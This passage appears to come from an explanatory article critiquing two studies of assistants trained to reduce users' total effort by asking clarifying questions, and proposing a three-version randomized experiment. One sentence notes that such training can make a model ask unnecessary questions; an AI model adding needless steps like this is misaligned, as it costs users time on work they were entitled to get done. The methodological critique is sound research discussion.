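A convincing test would compare three versions of a current assistant: one from before the new training, one trained to reduce the user's total effort, and one trained for just as long on judgments of single replies. Neither study with real users included the third, so their improvements could come partly from extra practice at the task. The picture study's results without questions make that less likely in that study. Both studies also used models with about 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading assistants.

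The requests should include clear ones in their usual proportion. In both studies, people began with a rough idea or an incomplete description, so questions were likely to help. The tests on written questions suggest that training can also make a model ask unnecessary questions, and nobody has measured how much of real users' time these take.

The developer would then compare the three versions in a randomized experiment like the one already described, and count the faulty answers that people accept. The trained assistant should save time overall without lowering quality, and the gain should hold for beginners and second-language speakers as well as for the average user. Over several weeks, people should also be able to write shorter opening messages without making more corrections.
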